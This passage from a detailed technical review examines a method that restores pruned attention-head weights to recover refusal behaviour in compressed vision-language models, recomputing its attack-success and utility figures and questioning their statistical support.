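| Qwen2.5-VL | Whole heads | 12.999 | 9.4% | 84.92 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | None | – | 10.2% | 74.96 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | HSR | 0.799 | 9.2% | 74.57 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | Whole heads | 14.234 | 9.4% | 74.73 |

Restoring whole heads put back about 650 times as many weights as HSR did in Qwen2.5-VL and 18 times as many in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3. The paper's text swaps these two multiples.

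A second mistake is in the ratio of safety realignment (RSR), the share of the pruning-induced rise in ASR that a repair reverses. Li and colleagues give an RSR of 20% for restoring whole heads in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3. But pruning raised the ASR from 8.6% to 10.2% and the repair lowered it to 9.4%, so the correct figure is 0.8/1.6, or 50%. HSR reached 62.5% on the same model, so its advantage is much smaller than reported.

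Restoring whole heads instead of selected weights raises ASR by only two unsafe answers out of 500 in Qwen2.5-VL and one in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3. Li and colleagues conclude that whole heads give worse safety because some of the additional weights are harmful, but these differences are far too small to show that safety is worse.

Restoring whole heads in Qwen2.5-VL put back around 4 million weights but did no better than HSR, which restored about 6,000, so most of the deleted weights in those heads seem to contribute little to refusal. Without a test that restores 6,000 randomly chosen weights in the same heads, it is unclear whether the safety scores identified the right weights or whether many other small selections would have changed a similar number of borderline answers.

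### Varying the three settings

Li and colleagues varied $q$, $p_{\max}$ and $h$ on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. Before repair, the pruned model had an average ASR of 17.60% and a utility of 65.17. The table lists most of the settings they tried:

| Setting varied | Value | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit $q$, with $h = 4$ and $p_{\max} = 70\%$ | 35% | 14.57% | 64.85 |
| | 40% | 14.98% | 64.88 |
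| | 45% | 15.19% | 64.84 |
| | 50% | 16.03% | 64.80 |
| Utility limit $p_{\max}$, with $h = 4$ and $q = 50\%$ | 55% | 16.03% | 64.87 |
| | 60% | 16.15% | 64.79 |
| | 70% | 16.03% | 64.80 |
| | 100% | 15.30% | 64.82 |
| Number of heads $h$, with $q = 50\%$ | 8 | 16.55% | 64.80 |
| | 12 | 15.92% | 64.90 |
| | 16 | 15.61% | 64.87 |
| | 20 | 16.22% | 64.86 |

Every repair in the table lowered the ASR but also reduced utility by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. The repaired models' utility scores differ by only 0.11 points, so they provide little evidence about which setting is best. Li and colleagues interpret the $q$ results as peaking at 40% and infer that weights important for safety also tend to be important for utility, but a difference of a few hundredths of a point is too small to support that inference.

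The safety limit had the clearest effect. Stricter limits gave lower attack success rates. The strictest limit tested was 35%, so the best setting may be below that.

Li and colleagues also report the ASR of 14.57% at this setting as their main result for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, so they seem to have chosen $q$ using the same prompts on which they evaluated the repair. This tends to make a method look better than it would on new prompts. The choice of $q$ matters a lot here, because the repair reversed the entire rise in ASR at 35% but would have reversed only 54% of it at 50%.

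The results for $p_{\max}$ are no evidence that the utility limit protects utility. Utility was 64.82 at 100%, which means no limit, and 64.80 at a limit of 70%. The ASR was also 0.73 points lower without the limit. That difference is only about seven answers out of 968 and may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that weights like J are better left out.

Four query heads share each key/value head in this model, so Li and colleagues tested $h$ in multiples of four. They found the lowest ASR with four heads and no consistent trend beyond that. They suggest that useful weights are unevenly distributed across the heads, though the fluctuations are only about one point.

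The paper gives the utility limit $p_{\max}$ for this last experiment as 4, which is impossible for a share of weights and probably a misprint, so the limit actually used is unclear. It can't be 70%, because four heads with that limit gave an ASR of 16.03% in the other experiments, higher than the 15.61% with 16 heads.

### Whether some weights harm safety

Raising $q$ only adds weights to the repair, so the added weights must account for the increase in ASR from 14.57% to 16.03%, or about 14 more unsafe answers out of 968. Li and colleagues infer that weights outside the top 35% for safety tend to harm it.

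The trend runs in the same direction at every step, so chance is a less likely explanation. But these weights may be harmful only in a pruned model. The unpruned LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral contains all of them, and its ASR is 14.69%, almost the same as after the best repair. As with the weights of 0.5 and −0.5, a restored weight could cause an error because another weight that normally offsets it is still missing.

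The inference is also less certain because the attack success rate fell when the utility limit was removed, a change that adds only weights from the bottom 30% for utility. Li and colleagues think a well-chosen limit excludes weights that contribute little to either safety or utility, but here the excluded weights appear to have helped, if they had any effect.

A more direct test would be to delete the suspect weights from the unpruned model and leave everything else intact. If the model then refused more harmful requests, the weights would themselves be reducing safety. If refusals stayed the same or fell, the problem would come from restoring the weights without the others they normally work with.

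### Restoring weights after SparseGPT

Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged, so they still have their original values when a pruned weight is restored. SparseGPT usually changes the surviving weights to compensate for each deletion. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine-learning research, calls this kind of adjustment weight reconstruction. Restoring a deleted weight does not undo the adjustment.

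In the earlier two-input example, SparseGPT deleted a weight of 0.4 on the first input and raised the weight on the second by 0.36. If HSR restores the 0.4 and leaves the second weight as it is, the output now contains an unwanted 0.36 times the second input. The squared errors are:

| State of the layer | Harmless data, inner product 0.9 | Harmful prompts, inner product 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight deleted, no compensation | 0.16 | 0.16 |
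| Weight deleted, with compensation | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Weight restored, compensation still in place | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Restoring the weight reduces the error on harmful prompts by more than half but roughly quadruples the error on harmless data. The repair could therefore improve safety but reduce utility, even though it only puts back one of the original model's weights.

Undoing the compensation would solve the problem in this two-weight example. In a real layer, each surviving weight has been adjusted to compensate for many deletions, so software can't simply subtract the adjustment for one of them. It could repeat the whole reconstruction with the restored weights marked as survivors. This would take more computation, and if the calibration data were again harmless, the new adjustments might still work badly on harmful prompts.

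Li and colleagues explain how SparseGPT scores and masks weights, but they don't mention the compensation step. If they left it out, the weights around the restored ones would be unchanged, just as they are after Wanda. Compensation then couldn't explain why Qwen2.5-VL stayed much safer after SparseGPT than after Wanda, and the difference would have to come from which weights each method deleted.

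If they did include compensation, the small size of the repair would have limited the harm. HSR restored only 0.133 of every 10,000 deleted weights in this experiment, and utility changed by 0.01 points. A larger repair could show the conflict more clearly.

### Restoring weights in a 2:4 pattern

The hardware format for 2:4 pruning stores only two weights from each group of four. If HSR restores a third without removing one of the others, the model may be safer, but the affected matrix can no longer use the format that makes 2:4 pruning fast.

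Each restored weight could replace one of the two surviving weights in its group, which would keep the 2:4 pattern but delete a weight with a higher utility score. Another option is to leave the 2:4 matrix unchanged, store the restored weights separately and add their contribution to the output. In Qwen2.5-VL, HSR restored 5.5 of every million weights deleted by 2:4 pruning, or about 16,500 if pruning deleted 3 billion. These would take up about 100 kilobytes, at 2 bytes for each value and 4 for its position. The extra calculation would take some time, but it would involve very few weights.

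Li and colleagues found that HSR lowered the attack success rate of two Qwen models after 2:4 pruning. They don't report whether the repaired models kept the 2:4 pattern, and they didn't measure running speed, so the result doesn't establish that a model can have both the restored safety and the full hardware benefit.

The selection rule is also less clear for 2:4 pruning. Suppose the utility scores in one group are 9, 8, 7 and 1. Pruning deletes the weight that scores 7, even if it belongs to the top half of the whole matrix. HSR can never restore this weight if it excludes everything in the top half, as the formula requires, but it can if it excludes only the weights that survived pruning. Li and colleagues don't make clear which they did.

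Another kind of repair avoids the problem by leaving the deleted weights at zero. *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation* (2025) introduces RestoreLCC, which edits activations to find important attention heads and estimates which directions of information these heads lost through pruning. It learns how strongly to add each direction back, and the paper reports that the repair preserves sparsity and running speed. However, RestoreLCC requires training and can overfit by strengthening directions that don't matter. It also aims to restore general performance in text-only models, so it is unclear whether training it on examples of refusals would restore them.

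### The earlier method for fine-tuned models

Before HSR, *NLSR* (Neuron-Level Safety Realignment; Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) repaired text-only language models by copying selected weights from a safer model. Four of the six researchers behind HSR also worked on NLSR. The models had lost safety because their fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. They were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the large weight matrices unchanged and trains pairs of small matrices whose product it adds to them. NLSR repairs entries in these small matrices.

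It first creates a safety reference model that is meant to be safer than the original. Let $W_0$ be the LoRA weights after ordinary supervised training and $W_a$ the weights after further training on human preferences for safe answers. NLSR continues in the same direction:

$$W_e = (1+\beta)W_a - \beta W_0$$

With the default $\beta$ of 0.9, an entry that rose from 0.10 to 0.14 during preference training becomes 0.176 in the reference model.

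Next, NLSR finds the entries that matter most for safety. It approximates each matrix with a simpler one that preserves its output on the responses in a set of safety examples, and selects the 20% of entries with the largest values. For each layer, it then computes the cosine similarity between the reference model and the fine-tuned model at these positions. A low similarity suggests that fine-tuning damaged the layer. NLSR uses the similarities to set the probability of repairing each layer, and copies the reference model's selected entries into the layers it picks.

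The main test used Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, 5% of which Yi and colleagues had replaced with harmful examples. NLSR lowered the share of unsafe responses from 56.6% to 20.4%, while SafeLoRA, an earlier method that adjusts whole layers, lowered it only to 52.1%. Accuracy on the task was 94.8% before the NLSR repair and 95.2% after it.

Yi and colleagues also ran the comparison with random weights that is missing from the HSR experiments:

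| Method of choosing entries | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| No repair | 56.6% |
| Random | 46.1% |
| Wanda | 31.4% |
| SNIP | 30.1% |
| NLSR's own method | 20.4% |

Choosing entries by their Wanda or SNIP scores worked about 15 points better than choosing them at random, which is good evidence that these scores carry useful information about safety. Random selection still produced more than a quarter of the improvement from NLSR's own method. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety-critical entries selected by chance. Copying almost any part of a safer model may also make the fine-tuned model somewhat safer.

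This doesn't show that the scores work equally well for HSR. NLSR replaces a fifth of the entries in each repaired matrix, while HSR restores a few weights per million. NLSR also copies from a model whose safety Yi and colleagues had first amplified. Without that amplification, the share of unsafe responses after repair rose from 29.9% to 44.4% on a news-classification task and from 25.1% to 41.5% on mathematics problems.

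HSR uses the unpruned model as its source, without amplification, so it has less safety to copy if that model's safety was weak. NLSR had a similar limit when Yi and colleagues aligned the initial model with supervised training but no preference training. The repair then reduced unsafe responses only from 53.3% to 46.6%.

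## How much safety the restoration recovers under different pruning methods

Li and colleagues calculate the ratio of safety realignment (RSR) from the attack success rates (ASRs) of the original, pruned and repaired models:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{pruned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{pruned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original}}}$$

For example, Qwen2.5-VL had an ASR of 1.88% before pruning, 14.47% after Wanda removed half its language-model weights, and 11.02% after HSR. HSR reversed 3.45 of the 12.59 percentage points that pruning had added, so the RSR is 27.4%. An RSR of 100% means the repaired model has the same ASR as the original, and a negative RSR means the repair made the pruned model less safe.

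### Repaired scores at 50% sparsity

The table covers all ten tests on LVLMs at 50% sparsity. ASR is again the average over SafeBench and Ch3Ef, and utility is the average over MMBench and DocVQA.

| Model | Pruning method | ASR, pruned | ASR, repaired | RSR | Utility, pruned | Utility, repaired | Restored per million deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | SNIP | 6.36% | 4.17% | 49% | 88.74 | 88.76 | 15.0 |
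| Qwen2.5-VL | Wanda | 14.47% | 11.02% | 27% | 88.56 | 88.57 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SparseGPT | 3.10% | 2.68% | 34% | 87.26 | 87.25 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | Wanda | 22.24% | 16.78% | 35% | 76.10 | 77.31 | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | Wanda | 17.60% | 14.57% | 104% | 65.17 | 64.85 | 38.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | Wanda | 18.12% | 17.09% | 37% | 64.98 | 64.65 | 180.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | Wanda | 17.71% | 16.99% | 15% | 70.66 | 70.47 | 79.9 |
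| Llama-3.2-Vision | Wanda | 8.98% | 7.93% | 17% | 67.39 | 65.45 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Wanda, 2:4 | 13.93% | 11.43% | 21% | 84.07 | 85.03 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | Wanda, 2:4 | 23.44% | 19.93% | 21% | 57.40 | 62.82 | 4.7 |

Li and colleagues give the last column in ten-thousandths, which are easy to misread as percentages. The LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna figure of 1.803 therefore means 0.018% of the deleted weights. The paper's text also swaps two of the LLaVA results. The 3.03-point fall belongs to the Mistral version and the 1.03-point fall to the Vicuna version.

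The six models together gave 520 unsafe answers out of 5,808 before pruning, 953 after ordinary Wanda pruning and 811 after the HSR repair. HSR therefore removed 142 of the 433 unsafe answers that pruning added, or about a third. The two Qwen models account for 86 of those 142.

The share of weights restored is a poor predictor of how much safety returns. Qwen2-VL regained the most points with the smallest share, roughly 5,000 weights if pruning deleted 3 billion. With a share more than 100 times as large, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna regained a fifth as many points. Li and colleagues suggest that each restored weight has more effect under grouped-query attention, because a key or value weight in Qwen2-VL affects seven heads instead of one. However, this sevenfold difference could explain only part of the hundredfold gap.

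HSR caused little loss of utility in most models. Utility changed by at most 0.02 points in Qwen2.5-VL without the 2:4 pattern, rose by 1.2 points in Qwen2-VL, and fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points in the LLaVA-NeXT models. The tradeoff was much worse for Llama-3.2-Vision, which gave 10 fewer unsafe answers out of 968 but about 96 more wrong answers to the 4,329 questions in MMBench. Its DocVQA score also fell by 1.7 points. Some of its drop in ASR may therefore come from further damage to the model. That explanation fits Qwen2-VL poorly, because its utility rose as its ASR fell.

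On Ch3Ef, the average ASR of the six models fell by 3.4 to 3.8 points for discrimination, toxicity and harm, and by less than 2.3 points for the other categories. Li and colleagues also repeated their question about setting up a fake investment to scam people. The repaired Qwen2.5-VL no longer listed steps for the fraud. It called the idea illegal and unethical, recommended talking to a financial professional and explained how to spot a scam.

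With 2:4 pruning, both Qwen models recovered about 21% of the lost safety, less than the 27% and 35% they recovered without the fixed pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that the pattern deletes some useful weights and happens to keep some that matter for safety, which would leave less safety for the repair to restore. The pattern also badly damaged Qwen2-VL, whose utility after the repair was still 23 points below the unpruned model's.

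HSR also worked on two text-only models pruned with Wanda at 50% sparsity, though the test had only 100 prompts. Unsafe answers fell from 6 to 4 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (an RSR of 33%) and from 23 to 19 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (21%). Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, fell from 77.80% to 76.97% in Qwen and from 82.17% to 80.73% in Llama. The test conditions favoured HSR, because Li and colleagues chose which heads and weights to restore using the other 420 prompts from the same benchmark, whereas for the LVLMs they used examples from a different dataset. According to their table, they restored about 1.5 of every million deleted weights in the text-only models, but the share given in the text is about ten times as high.

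These experiments compare models more thoroughly than pruning methods. Li and colleagues tested SNIP and SparseGPT only on Qwen2.5-VL, and 2:4 pruning only on the two Qwen models; all other experiments used Wanda. HSR also chooses which weights to restore using the same kind of score used to prune the model. The higher RSR with SNIP could therefore mean that SNIP's damage is easier to repair, or that its scores are better at identifying the right weights to restore. Pruning with Wanda and choosing the weights to restore with SNIP would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that combination.

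### Other levels of sparsity

Li and colleagues repeated the repair on Qwen2-VL at three levels of sparsity, again with Wanda. They don't give the RSR for these tests, but it follows from the ASRs:

| Sparsity | ASR, pruned | ASR, repaired | RSR | Utility, pruned | Utility, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.69% | 10.01% | 17% | 82.79 | 82.65 |
| 50% | 22.24% | 16.78% | 35% | 76.10 | 77.31 |
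| 60% | 27.05% | 25.61% | 7% | 48.17 | 63.37 |

HSR restores 7% of the lost safety at 60% sparsity, which contradicts the paper's claim that it restores more than 14% even in the worst case. Li and colleagues think there is little safety to recover at 40% sparsity, where the damage is moderate, and that at 60% the model has lost too much for a small repair to help.

At 60% sparsity, pruning reduced the model's utility by 37.8 points, and HSR recovered 15.2 of them, or 40%. It is strange that a repair meant for safety was almost six times as effective at restoring utility. Li and colleagues don't report how many weights HSR restored at this sparsity. If the share was similar to that at 50%, it was a few thousand out of nearly 4 billion.

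They explain the gain by saying that safety-critical weights also help somewhat with ordinary tasks, an effect that becomes noticeable once a model is badly damaged. That would explain a small improvement, but hardly one of 15 points.

Research on "super weights", individual weights that some language models can't work without, offers one possible explanation. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the known super weights of OLMo-7B. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 73.3% to 60.5%. If pruning at 60% deleted a weight like this and HSR restored it, utility could jump.

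There are good reasons to doubt that this happened in Qwen2-VL. The known super weights are in the feed-forward blocks, where HSR restores nothing. They also have large values and receive very strong inputs, so they should have high Wanda scores and survive pruning. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and measured no effect, although size alone may not be enough to identify a super weight.

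In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) found something similar in the attention blocks of many language models, where a few positions in the queries and keys hold extremely large values. These values matter most when a model has to use information from its prompt instead of facts it learned in training. MMBench and DocVQA both depend on an image in the prompt, and seven query heads in Qwen2-VL share each key head, so restoring a few weights that feed one of these large values might help the model read the image. But this too is only a hypothesis, because each value is a sum over thousands of weights and HSR can restore only those that Wanda ranked low.

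A simpler possibility is that the pruned model often failed for one reason, such as writing a sentence where the scoring software expected a letter. A slight change could then correct hundreds of answers at once. This would fit the results for Qwen2-VL, where the utility gain grows with the damage, from −0.1 points at 40% sparsity to 1.2 at 50%, 5.4 with the 2:4 pattern and 15.2 at 60%. The jump could also come from a mistake in one evaluation. Repeating the experiment with half of the restored weights at a time would show whether one or two of them cause it.

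Whatever its cause, the jump makes the safety result at 60% harder to interpret, because a more capable model can also write harmful answers that it was too damaged to write before. The 7% may therefore understate how much refusals recovered.

### How many answers changed

The average ASR combines 500 prompts from SafeBench with 468 from Ch3Ef, so many of the improvements come down to a few answers. Let $p_b$ be the share of unsafe answers on benchmark $b$ before the repair, $r_b$ the share after it and $n_b$ the number of prompts. A rough 95% confidence interval for the fall in average ASR is

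$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_b (p_b - r_b) \pm 1.96 \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{p_b(1-p_b) + r_b(1-r_b)}{n_b}}$$

If an interval includes zero, chance alone could plausibly account for the improvement. These are the results for the ten tests:

| Model and pruning method | Unsafe answers, original | Pruned | Repaired | Fall in ASR (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, SNIP | 18 | 61 | 40 | 2.19 | 0.2 to 4.2 |
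| Qwen2.5-VL, Wanda | 18 | 139 | 106 | 3.45 | 0.5 to 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, SparseGPT | 18 | 30 | 26 | 0.42 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL, Wanda | 65 | 215 | 162 | 5.46 | 1.9 to 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, Wanda | 141 | 169 | 140 | 3.03 | −0.2 to 6.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, Wanda | 147 | 174 | 164 | 1.03 | −2.3 to 4.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3, Wanda | 123 | 169 | 162 | 0.72 | −2.6 to 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, Wanda | 26 | 87 | 77 | 1.05 | −1.4 to 3.5 |
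| Qwen2.5-VL, Wanda 2:4 | 18 | 135 | 111 | 2.50 | −0.5 to 5.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, Wanda 2:4 | 65 | 228 | 194 | 3.51 | −0.1 to 7.2 |

Only three of the ten intervals exclude zero, all for Qwen models. The intervals are probably too wide, because the formula treats the two sets of answers as independent even though both models answered the same prompts.

The amount of narrowing depends on how many answers changed in each direction, but Li and colleagues report only totals. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna gave 10 fewer unsafe answers after the repair. If 10 answers became safe and none became unsafe, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries. If 40 became safe and 30 became unsafe, the net change would also be 10, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time.

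Even the best result for SparseGPT, from Qwen2.5-VL, is inconclusive. After the repair, the model gave one fewer unsafe answer on SafeBench and three fewer on Ch3Ef. If only those four answers changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

The ASR fell on both benchmarks in all ten tests, which together are more convincing than most of them are separately. If HSR did nothing, the average ASR would fall in all of ten independent tests about once in 1,000 tries. These ten aren't independent, because six involve the same two Qwen models and all use the same prompts. Even so, HSR very likely has some effect on these benchmarks, at least with the settings Li and colleagues chose.

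The intervals also don't account for variation in the calibration examples. Each result comes from one random seed, 727 for the Qwen models and 0 for the others, and a different sample of examples would change which weights Wanda deletes and which HSR restores.

### Why RSR can mislead

RSR divides by the safety lost to pruning, so it becomes unstable when that loss is small. With SparseGPT, Qwen2.5-VL gave only 12 more unsafe answers than before pruning, so changing one answer moves the RSR by about 8 percentage points. With Wanda, it gave 121 more, and changing one answer moves the RSR by less than 1 percentage point.

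Even if the loss from pruning were known exactly, the RSR of 34% for SparseGPT would have a rough 95% interval of −90% to 155%. The interval would be 4% to 51% for Wanda on the same model, and 13% to 58% for Wanda on Qwen2-VL. The ranking of the three pruning methods by RSR therefore means very little.

RSR can be high even when pruning caused little safety loss to repair, as the results for LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 show. On SafeBench, pruning added only 8 unsafe answers and HSR removed 5, for an RSR of 62.5%. On Ch3Ef, pruning added 38 and HSR removed 2, for an RSR of about 5%.

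The paper's most impressive result, 104% recovery for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, has the same weakness. The repaired model gave 140 unsafe answers and the original gave 141, so the excess over 100% comes from a difference of one answer.

This result also depends on the settings, which Li and colleagues seem to have chosen on the test prompts. The RSR would have been 54% with the safety limit at 50% instead of 35%, and 36% with eight heads instead of four at that limit. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and testing the repair on another would give a fair estimate. The other models' results could be too high for the same reason if they chose those settings similarly.

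### The missing control and the lack of replications

Li and colleagues did not test restoring the same number of randomly chosen weights, so these results don't show how much of the recovery depends on which weights they restored.

A random control would have to restore weights similar in size and location to those HSR restores. If the random weights were mostly small ones from other layers, they would probably have less effect than HSR's for reasons unrelated to safety. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) deals with this problem in an experiment that deletes 1,000 selected weights. The researchers sort the weights in each matrix into ten bins by size, then randomly draw as many unselected weights from each bin as it has selected ones. A control for HSR could use the same method, drawing only from weights that pruning had deleted in the chosen heads.

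*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports a restoration experiment with controls of this kind, on a vision transformer that sorts images into classes. After Wanda had removed 70% of the weights, restoring the deleted weights in a class's "circuit", the part of the network that helps recognise that class, raised average accuracy on the class from 70% to 84%. Restoring weights in random sets of the network's units undid at most 22% of the damage, and restoring weights with matching scores from outside the circuit undid even less. This is good evidence that the choice of weights mattered. But the repair restored about 3 million of 84.9 million weights, a far larger share than HSR restores, so it doesn't show that restoring a few weights per million would be enough.

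The experiment also gives a reason to test repaired models on harmless requests. With one way of choosing weights, the network mislabelled images of other classes as the target class 80 percentage points more often. A repair that similarly made a language model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not, would lower its ASR and get a high RSR, and MMBench and DocVQA might not reveal the problem.

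No independent group appears to have published a replication of HSR, and the closest later studies don't use it as a baseline. Li, Wang and Duan compare their safety-oriented pruning with ordinary pruning methods. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) prunes language models and LVLMs to make them safer, and on LVLMs it compares its method with a fine-tuning method and a safety prompt. Elluru and colleagues study which components pruning damages but don't test a repair. The recovery rates therefore come from one paper, which used a single automatic judge.

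### Repair compared with a better choice of pruning method

For Qwen2.5-VL, changing the pruning method improved safety much more than repairing the model did. HSR lowered the ASR after Wanda pruning from 14.47% to 11.02%. Using SNIP instead of Wanda, without repair, gave an ASR of 6.36% and slightly higher utility (88.74 compared with 88.57). The repaired Wanda model gave 106 unsafe answers, and the unrepaired SNIP model gave 61. The 4.66-point difference in ASR has a rough 95% interval of 2.2 to 7.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the test prompts.

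On the same scale as RSR, switching from Wanda to SNIP avoided 64% of the safety loss, and switching to SparseGPT avoided 90%. HSR recovered 27%. SparseGPT lowered utility by 1.3 points compared with Wanda, and both alternatives need more computation during pruning. SNIP also needs much more memory because it calculates gradients through the whole model. Developers need this extra computation and memory only once, however, and the finished model has the same sparsity.

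The same methods may not be the safest for other models. Li and colleagues compared all three on only one LVLM, and *Fewer Weights, More Problems* found that SparseGPT more than doubled the success rate of jailbreaks against a text-only Qwen model. The loss of utility can also be larger. In *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, the text-only LLaMA-7B averaged 59.99% on ordinary tasks before pruning, 54.09% after Wanda removed half its weights, and 48.99% after SparseGPT removed half.

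Developers who can keep more of the weights can also prune less instead of repairing the model. Qwen2-VL was safer and more capable at 40% sparsity without repair, with an ASR of 10.69% and a utility of 82.79, than at 50% sparsity with HSR, where its ASR was 16.78% and its utility was 77.31.

HSR can still improve safety after a well-chosen pruning method. SNIP followed by HSR brought Qwen2.5-VL's ASR down to 4.17% with no loss of utility, and SparseGPT followed by HSR gave the lowest ASR, 2.68%, though that last improvement was only four answers. HSR is most useful to someone who still has the original model but has to keep a particular pruned version, for instance because the hardware requires a 2:4 pattern. Even then, it would make sense to try another way of choosing the weights within that pattern first, since Li and colleagues tested 2:4 pruning only with Wanda.

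## Safety loss when whole layers or image tokens are pruned

Li and colleagues tested HSR only on models in which pruning had set individual weights to zero. They did not test it on models that had lost whole layers or channels, or on models that discard image tokens, and no later study appears to have done so. Removing layers or image tokens can also weaken refusal, but neither produces the partly zeroed attention heads that HSR repairs. We can therefore only infer from the method's design whether it could work in these cases.

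### Refusal after removing layers

The best evidence on layer removal comes from *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, which covers four text-only models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The researchers scored each layer by its Block Influence, one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, so a layer that barely changes its input scores close to zero. They removed the lowest-scoring layers, choosing how many separately for each model so that its abilities would be damaged but still measurable. The models' losses therefore can't be ranked against one another.

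Refusals of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51% in a test with 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. The loss occurred even though the 126 calibration examples used to score the layers included some refusals, with about a sixth of the examples drawn from safety data.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 phrases. They checked this rule by hand on 240 responses and found it was right 92% of the time and missed a few refusals. They did not judge whether the other responses to unsafe prompts were harmful, so the results show a large loss of refusals but not how much harmful help the pruned models would give. Some of those responses were probably useless, because the same cuts reduced the models' scores in mathematics and function calling (writing commands for other software) to 7% or less of their original values.

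### What retraining brought back

The researchers retrained each pruned model on one million tokens of text, divided equally among six kinds of data. One was safety data, a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The unpruned model generated the answers, so this repair, like HSR, requires the original model. The researchers trained small LoRA matrices in every remaining layer for fewer than 400 updates.

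To judge the result, it is necessary to look at harmless prompts too. Let $u$ be the share of unsafe prompts that a model refuses and $b$ the share of harmless ones. The researchers combine them into a balanced score:

$$\text{balanced score} = \frac{u + (1-b)}{2}$$

A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does a model that refuses nothing. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives $u-b$, the gap between the two refusal rates, which shows how well the model tells unsafe prompts from harmless ones. These gaps follow from the published scores, which are rounded, so they may be off by about two points:

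| Model | Layers removed | Gap before pruning | Gap after pruning | Gap after retraining | Harmless prompts refused after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 66 points | 25 | 73 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 46 points | 17 | 40 | 59% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 48 points | 14 | 54 | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 70 points | 45 | 63 | 16% |

Retraining closed most of the gap in every model. Training on 4.48 million tokens instead of one million made little difference to safety, though mathematics performance kept improving. The recovery may be smaller than it looks, because the models learned from answers in the original model's wording and the test works by matching stock phrases.

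The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B show why refusal rates on harmless and unsafe prompts have to be read together. The unpruned model refused 51% of the harmless prompts and 97% of the unsafe ones, and retraining the pruned model on its answers restored this excessive caution. After retraining on a different mixture with no safety data, the pruned model refused only 6% of the harmless prompts, but also only 50% of the unsafe ones. Its balanced score was 0.72, almost the same as the unpruned model's 0.73, even though it refused only about half as many unsafe prompts.

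### Whether HSR could repair a missing layer

HSR relies on the weights that survive in each head. After ordinary pruning at 50% sparsity, a restored weight joins about half of the head's original weights. If the whole layer is removed, a few restored weights would have almost no other weights to combine with. A restored weight in the value matrix could still produce a number, but that number would not reach the rest of the model without the matching weights in the output matrix.

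Restoring complete heads is more plausible. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so a layer with only one or two heads and no feed-forward block can still run. A developer could calculate Ships on the original model, find the highest-scoring heads in the removed layers and put them back. This would lose some of the savings from pruning, since each restored layer needs its own matrices and must store keys and values for every position.

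HSR would also fail if the important heads are in the layers that remain. Those heads still have all their weights, so HSR would find nothing to restore, but their inputs no longer pass through the missing layers. Retraining can adapt the remaining layers to the altered inputs, which HSR can't do. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* also tested a repair without training, which patches the model's internal state where layers are missing. It recovered some function calling and structured output, but on average across the six abilities it did clearly worse than retraining in all four models.

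For LVLMs, the closest evidence concerns the vision encoder. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) used the image representation from an earlier encoder layer and skipped the remaining layers. This made harmful answers significantly more likely in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2. The result is relevant to pruning because permanently deleting the skipped layers would give the same answers. The researchers reduced the harm with a form of reinforcement learning that trains the model on representations from different encoder layers. HSR restores weights only in the language model, which this kind of pruning leaves intact.

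### Refusal after removing image tokens

In *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) removed 75% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using six selection methods and random removal in separate tests. TRIM, FitPrune and SparseVLM choose which tokens to keep by their relevance to the user's text, while HiPrune, PruMerge and FasterVLM use patterns within the image.

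In the table, ASR is the average over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailbreakV-28K, and utility is the average over four tests of ordinary vision and language skills. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over the image:

| Tokens removed by | ASR | Utility | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 54.0% | 64.5 | 3.39 |
| Random choice | 52.7% | 63.0 | 3.20 |
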